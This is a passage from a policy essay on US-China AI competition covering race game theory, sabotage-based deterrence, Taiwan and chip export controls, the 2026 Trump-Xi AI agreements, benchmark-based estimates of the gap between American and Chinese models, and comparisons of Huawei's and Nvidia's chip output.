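If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 50, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If the harm is set at 200, a country should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because racing then yields −15.5 and holding back yields −20.

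A larger catastrophe doesn't help in that last situation, because both figures fall by the same amount and the difference between them remains 4.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this bleak conclusion with a much fuller model, in which players afraid of coming second go ahead however large the shared disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 200, the table allows either outcome, depending on what each government expects of the other.

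*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If racing does have that effect, a government that races because it fears its rival will do so may provoke the rival into racing. Supporters reply that Beijing could promise to hold back and carry on in secret, and the country that kept its word would fall behind.

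In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence China is sprinting for superintelligence, and that American claims that it is could provoke such a sprint and give companies an argument against regulation. China's spending and its coolness towards the H200 support the first point. The second is harder to show, because Beijing began pushing for its own chip industry long before the present rhetoric, and American labs would have commercial reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. I think Washington's chip policy matters more than its officials' talk of a race.

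Wargames offer another kind of evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies and decide what to develop, what to regulate and whom to work with as the technology advances. Races tended to destabilise the games. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. The paper relies on facilitators' observations over four years, with no control group, and a game designed to teach people about the dangers of AI is likely to make racing look dangerous. The paper is probably more useful as evidence of how agreements break down.

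### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also fear that racing could provoke rivals, but they think this danger could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. The rivals would start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centres if all else failed. Because every government can foresee this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

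They advise making the threat clearer and less likely to escalate, for instance by building data centres away from cities. They oppose a secret American crash programme because it would invite attack. They want the United States to keep competing, and they support chip controls and more chipmaking at home.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial training until very late. Amodei says AI was already speeding up its own development by the summer of 2026, and there is no public sign that Beijing responded with sabotage. Either this was well short of what would provoke Beijing to act, or Beijing has no threshold it is willing to enforce. An attack might achieve little, since the company could keep copies of the model elsewhere. Bombing a data centre on American soil would also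 be an act of war.

Limited sabotage could even make an accident more likely. Suppose an attack cuts the leading team's capability in the earlier example from 1.5 to 1.3. The team is now only 0.2 ahead, so it lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. Sabotage helps only if it persuades the leader to stop. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Beijing would have the strongest motive to act while the United States was still building that advantage.

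### Taiwan

The chips that give the United States its advantage come mostly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. One theory is that these factories protect the island, because China also needs their chips and would lose access to them in a war. Export controls weaken that protection, because China has less to lose if it already can't buy the best chips.

Suppose the United States gets ten units of new computing power a year, nine of them from Taiwan, and China gets one, made at home. A blockade of Taiwan would leave each country with one. China would lose nothing and eliminate a tenfold disadvantage in new supply. If China had been buying four more units from Taiwan, it would lose 80 percent of its own supply. These numbers are invented, and chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, but cutting China off from Taiwanese chips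 still gives it a stronger incentive to blockade the island.

Chip controls probably add only a small incentive for China to attack Taiwan, compared with everything else at stake. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, and a war would put much of China's trade at risk. Chinese companies still buy many chips from Taiwan that the controls don't cover. Capturing the factories wouldn't secure the supply, because they can't run for long without foreign machines, parts and servicing. The controls may also make the PLA somewhat less capable of winning a war over Taiwan.

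Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily restore the protection, because Beijing is choosing to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On balance, the controls seem to slightly raise China's incentive to attack Taiwan. The effect would be much larger if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from chips made just off their coast. Officials who think AI will be decisive therefore have the most reason to worry about Taiwan, and they are often the strongest supporters of controls. Making more chips elsewhere would reduce what a blockade could achieve, but it might also weaken America's reasons for defending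 the island.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the Washington meeting in September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House did announce that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version, which still calls it AI.

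The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

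In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on what Trump called "minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, Trump said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

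Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing went ahead with the talks anyway, so controls don't make talks impossible. But the two leaders have so far accepted nothing that requires much of either of them, so controls might still prevent a more demanding agreement.

Very little of it can be checked, either. Each side can test whether the other answers the incident channel, but not whether it is failing to report an incident. Americans can run safety tests on Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese researchers can test the best American models only without access to their weights, if at all. The military pledge is the hardest to verify because a software setting may determine whether a weapon waits for a person's approval, and an inspector could not reliably check that setting in wartime.

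A limit on training large models would be easier to monitor, because training takes so much space and electricity. Training the trillion-parameter model described earlier would take 26 days on 100,000 H100s, but about 17 months on a hidden cluster of 5,000. Better methods would shorten that. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a new model or running an old one, so inspectors would need access to the computers or to the companies.

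According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei would support a pause only if it included China and outsiders could verify it. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside American companies is a possible starting point, but a pause would require similar access at DeepSeek, Alibaba and any military laboratory capable of training a large model. Trump and Xi have announced nothing that provides for this access.

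## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

The earlier example of a six-month safety pause assumed an American lead of eight months. That is roughly what the US government measured in spring 2026, but other careful estimates from the same year range from about one to eleven months. Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests, and the rest from people answering different questions.

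In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models first matched today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

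### Epoch's index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt, and the score is usually the share they solve. According to the research group Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer shows which models are better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining several dozen benchmarks into one scale.

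The joining relies on overlap. If some models took both an old test and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer test is. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the first with a model that took only the second. Its statistical method gives each AI model a capability, gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicts:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

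A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, Kimi K3 should score 81 percent and Claude Fable 5 should score 92 percent.

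To convert scores into a time gap, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no more than one point above it. Calculated for each day from 2023 to about the start of 2026, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

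Applying the same rule to later scores from Epoch AI gives the gap around each Chinese release that shortened it in the first seven months of 2026:

| Release | Model | ECI | Gap the day before | Gap on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 31 March | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 7.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 19 May | Qwen 3.7 Max | 153.6 | 5.9 months | 5.2 months |
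| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 7.1 months | 4.4 months |

The gap for Kimi K3 is 4.4 months, measured from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 to K3's own release. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, while the previous American leader, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2.

The gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so people can make it look large or small by choosing the date. These figures show no trend. K3 was still the best Chinese model on the index in early August. If no Chinese model passed it before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the gap had grown back to 7.6 months by then.

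The results are also sensitive to small changes in the scores and the tolerance. Qwen 3.6 Plus counts as level with GPT-5 Pro only because it was 0.9 points behind, within Epoch's one-point tolerance. With a tolerance of half a point, the gap on 31 March would have been 7.8 months instead of 4.4. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which by the same rule gives a gap of anywhere from 2.8 to 5.3 months, before allowing for errors in the American scores.

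### From points to months

A quicker method is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. That is a lag of 6.4 months if the frontier gains 15 points a year, or four months if it gains 24.

Epoch AI's estimates of the pace are close to the lower figure. Its first estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier rate. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. The frontier moved faster between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, gaining 6.6 points, or about 18 a year, but two releases are a poor basis for a trend.

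Even so, Epoch's headline figure for those 8 points is four months, mainly because it used a generous statistical test. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the same data gave a gap of six months, which matters when the four-month figure is cited as proof that China is catching up.

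The two methods agree for Kimi K3. The model was about 5 points behind Fable 5, a gap of 4.4 months at 14 points a year.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests rather than relying on scores that developers publish. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The developers had no access to two of them, PortBench and a restricted set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

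CAISI's statistical method resembles Epoch's but works with individual tasks. It assigns each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of success. The five fields count equally. CAISI reports the results on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. It should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

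CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Epoch's index also puts the two models within a point of each other, but Epoch counts the gap from when American models moved past that level, which on its scores happened with GPT-5 Pro in October. By that rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro was six and a half months behind when it came out. The two estimates differ by about two months even though the organisations agree about how good the model is.

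DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. A comparison of some of CAISI's scores shows how that could happen:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing public software) | 81% | 74% | 73% |
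| PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 32% |

The older public tests are so close to saturated that models get similar scores on them even when they differ a great deal on harder work. The last column suggests that this is why the Chinese models do worse on PortBench, since the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, drops just as sharply. This is simpler than the common explanation that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks, so the models do worse on tests they haven't seen. That may also be true, but a developer that reports mostly the older tests will look close to the frontier whether or not it has tuned its models.

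In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed Zhipu's new model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had changed its tests since the earlier report, so the smaller gap does not show that China gained two months. It had dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and added a test of building software exploits. Zhipu had claimed that its model performed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were only one or two months old.

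### Votes and percentages

Visitors to Arena, a public website, type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then calculates the ratings that best predict the votes, again on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to State of AI, Chinese models had reached the top five by mid-2026 but had never ranked first.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead on Arena at 2.7 percent. The top rating was about 1,500, so the lead was around 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure is close to meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent without any model changing. Voters also judge style and helpfulness more easily than whether a long proof is correct, and on easy requests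 both answers may be fine. Arena is therefore a reasonable guide to which model people like using, but a poor guide to which one could find a flaw in a bank's software.

Other percentages are just as hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, was reporting about 3 percent. A falling percentage may mean that Chinese models are catching up, or only that all models are nearing the maximum score on the test.

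### Kimi K3 and after

Kimi K3 is the hardest recent model to compare with American ones because its results vary so widely from one measure to another. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The list included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

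The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests using weights its makers choose, ranked K3 third in the world. On that index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The estimates differ largely because the indexes give weight to different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems, in which K3 was strong, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis weighting.

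Zvi's *On Kimi K3* argues that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice and is about as good as expected for a Chinese model of its size. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on an entirely private test of office work with thousands of files, which counts against dismissing the model as a product of tuning for benchmarks.

Its successor looked even closer at first. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. K3 had scored 57 in July, but on an earlier version of the index, so the lower score does not mean K3.1 Pro is a step backwards. Six weeks later, on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11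 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The article also reported that, on a different index, K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to match an American model.

The gap was probably growing at the end of 2026, as it usually does between major Chinese releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine months. That would be longer than at any point in the first seven months of the year, but well within the range since 2023. A gap that stayed above eight months after the next major Chinese release would be evidence of a lasting change.

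### What the scores leave out

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners had it from April, and the public got the related Fable 5 only in June. Counting Mythos from February raises K3's backward-looking gap only slightly, from 4.4 months to 4.7, because K3 is well below Mythos and GPT-5.4 Pro came out soon afterwards. It affects the forward-looking gap much more, because it gives China a higher target and sets it earlier. No public index includes the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. Chinese labs may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American labs spend about a month longer on safety testing.

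Most rankings also leave out the cost of getting the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in July an average task on its index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Opus 4.8, but only $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports $2.11 per task for K3.1 Pro, on a revised set of tests. So China's strongest models are not its cheap ones. On the private office test, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Prices include profit or subsidy, so they only roughly reflect how much computing a model uses. But when a model needs more computing, a country short of chips can't run it for as many people.

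Using open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones causes a smaller error. Qwen 3.6 Plus was the best Chinese model on Epoch's index when it came out, but Alibaba offered it only as a service. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro before the promised release of its weights in November. A study limited to open weights would have missed Qwen 3.6 Plus and counted K3.1 Pro late.

### Choosing a measure for each purpose

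The gap looks wider on cyber tests than on general scores, which matters to anyone who wants a lead in order to repair software first. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is a concern for small firms with weak defences. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available marks for building exploits, against 57 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was Zhipu's newest model when the press was reporting that the company could rival Mythos at finding bugs.

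Defenders and officials planning a safety pause also need the forward-looking gap, which is how long a rival will take to match the leader's current models. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's general level in March 2027, 11 months after its April release, or around the end of 2026 if Moonshot or Zhipu kept up its recent pace. The projection used a preliminary score for K3 that Epoch later raised by almost two points, so Chinese models may reach that level sooner.

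The argument that a lead compounds depends on how much AI helps with AI research. The best evidence would come from testing companies' internal models on that research, but almost no such results are public. General scores could be a poor guide to how well a model does this work. For example, K3 has a lower ECI than Fable 5 but matched it on KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for AI chips.

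For surveillance and many military uses, a model needs only to be good enough for the job and cheap enough to run everywhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be more useful to a police force than K3.1 Pro, although it is much further behind. Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

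If the purpose is to shape the technology other countries use, market share is a better measure than any test of ability. China leads on that measure among some groups, such as developers who use OpenRouter. Download figures are more mixed. DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But when CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, it found that in its first month people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Downloads also don't measure use very well, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and nobody can download the closed American models.

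## Counting each country's computing power

Official figures are too sparse to compare American and Chinese compute, so analysts estimate it. They multiply the number of chips of each type that a company makes by that type's rating relative to Nvidia's H100.

The H100's quadrillion operations a second are for 16-bit numbers. It can do 1,979 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much training and inference. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 in *AI Chip Sales*, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds.

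### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

Nvidia reports its revenue, so Epoch AI can divide that by estimated prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, then check the result against the shipments Nvidia has disclosed. Because Huawei discloses much less, Epoch instead estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and how many chips that memory would be enough for.

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Huawei's new Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. This memory is adequate for reading a user's prompt, because that work is mostly arithmetic. The 950DT uses HBM, which makes it better at writing the answer, a task that depends more on fast memory.

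| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 870,000 |

The ratings come from the chips' advertised speeds. The 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as the H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's 16-bit speed as 752 trillion operations a second, 76 percent of the H100's. Epoch's own total is 880,000.

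Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly Blackwell Ultra and its successor, Rubin. Together they would equal 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Using unrounded figures, Huawei's total computing power would be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or up to 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

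The estimate for Nvidia may be too high. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 5.9 million Blackwells would equal just under 15 million H100s. Reaching 23 million would require many Rubin chips, and Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia shipped only Blackwells all year, Huawei's share would be 6 percent.

### Why memory limits Huawei now and processors will later

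Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on ChangXin, a smaller Chinese firm called XMC, and smugglers. ChangXin was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, though in Epoch's model it reaches 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

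If HBM is the limit, a company's computing output equals the HBM it can get multiplied by the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and pairs 2.7 times as much compute with each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times the output. Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and the gap in compute per gigabyte to widen to nine times. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

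Epoch also considered an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia. Its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but this would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would still get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

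The ninefold figure depends on Epoch's guess that Rubin Ultra, which it expects to be Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports had put it at a terabyte. With a terabyte, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would be little more than twofold, and Huawei's share in the smuggling case would be around 40 percent. But HBM is scarce for Nvidia too, and Nvidia gets far more compute from the same supply by putting less in each chip. Huawei could do the same only if SMIC could make many more processors for it.

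Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each about twice as fast as the one before. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain must come from bigger pieces of silicon or more pieces in each package. Bigger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and a fault in assembly can ruin the whole package. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its transistors are about twice as dense as Huawei's. By 2027 its best chip should be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's at 4-bit arithmetic. The 970 should come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

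In Epoch's most optimistic case for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to split a processor's circuits between stacked layers of silicon, a design it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without finer printing, and some signals travel shorter distances. Huawei says partly folding its 2026 phone chip raised transistor density by 54 percent. It plans its first folded Ascend chip for 2030 and aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

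Epoch shows why Huawei is starting with phones. If 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same rate of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. If two of those large chips were stacked without testing, the chance that both worked would be under 2 percent. Huawei's task is easier than this, because the pieces in an Ascend 950 are only about 400 square millimetres. At that size 35 percent would work, and testing them before stacking would avoid much of the loss from stacking. AI chips are also harder to cool, since they use hundreds of watts each and a phone chip uses perhaps ten. Nvidia reportedly intends to stack processors in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei and on a much finer process.

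### McGuire's earlier estimate

Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He wrote the article to argue against selling the H200 to China, so he deliberately tested his case on generous assumptions about Huawei:

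| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips, high case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In his middle case, with half as many Huawei chips, the share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

McGuire's high case for 2025 was double the highest public forecast he had found for finished chips, and it turned out to be about right. Epoch puts Huawei's production that year at 800,000 chips and SemiAnalysis at 805,000. For 2026, Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between his middle and high cases. So his middle case was too low in both years, though Huawei relied heavily on foreign memory and on processors it got from TSMC through a front company.

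McGuire scaled up chip counts from public forecasts, while Epoch estimated its counts from the supply of memory. McGuire rated chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US rules. This gives the same result as Epoch's method for Huawei's chips, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long keeps the same TPP. Nvidia's B300 is more than twice as fast at four bits as at eight, so it counts as about 3.4 H100s by TPP, which uses the four-bit speed, but only 2.5 by Epoch's method. McGuire's statement that the best American chip is about five times as powerful as the 910C fits the four-bit figure better.

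His high case for Huawei in 2026 converts to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses. If that is 4 percent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would be making about 32 million. He and Epoch agree on 4 percent partly by luck, because his figures for both companies are about 40 percent higher than Epoch's.

McGuire and Epoch also explain the 950's low speed differently, though both explanations could be true. McGuire thought SMIC might be having trouble, because the new chip was slower than the 910C. Epoch points out that Huawei shrank each piece of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working pieces from each wafer.

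### Whether Huawei's chips deliver their rated speed

H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, which can overstate their actual performance. DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, while its specifications imply 76 percent. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 share would be 3.0 percent instead of 3.8 percent.

Some of a chip's computing power can be lost in practice, and for training, all of it can be. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only for inference. Huawei's software could improve quickly as more Chinese labs have to use it. The gains could be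 large, since changing the inference software on an Nvidia rack raised its output almost fivefold in a SemiAnalysis test.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips and provides about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with 180 for an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwells. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so distant chips will share links that may become congested. The design suits models made of many small "experts", only a few of which are used for each token, provided the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

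Linking chips together doesn't add to the totals above, which already count every chip at full speed. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire recalled that US officials had assumed Huawei could link chips without losing performance. He argued that what mattered was how many systems Huawei could build. Even in his high case, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

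Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with 860 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

### Adding up what each country can use

A year's chip production is a poor measure of the computing power a country can use today, which depends on the chips it already has and those it can rent. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips sold in recent years, not counting smuggled or rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 percent.

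ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Chinese buyers had legally imported about 460,000 and smuggled in about 450,000. Chinese firms had made about 900,000, including 700,000 made by Huawei. The largest part, about a million, was computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad, mostly in South-East Asia.

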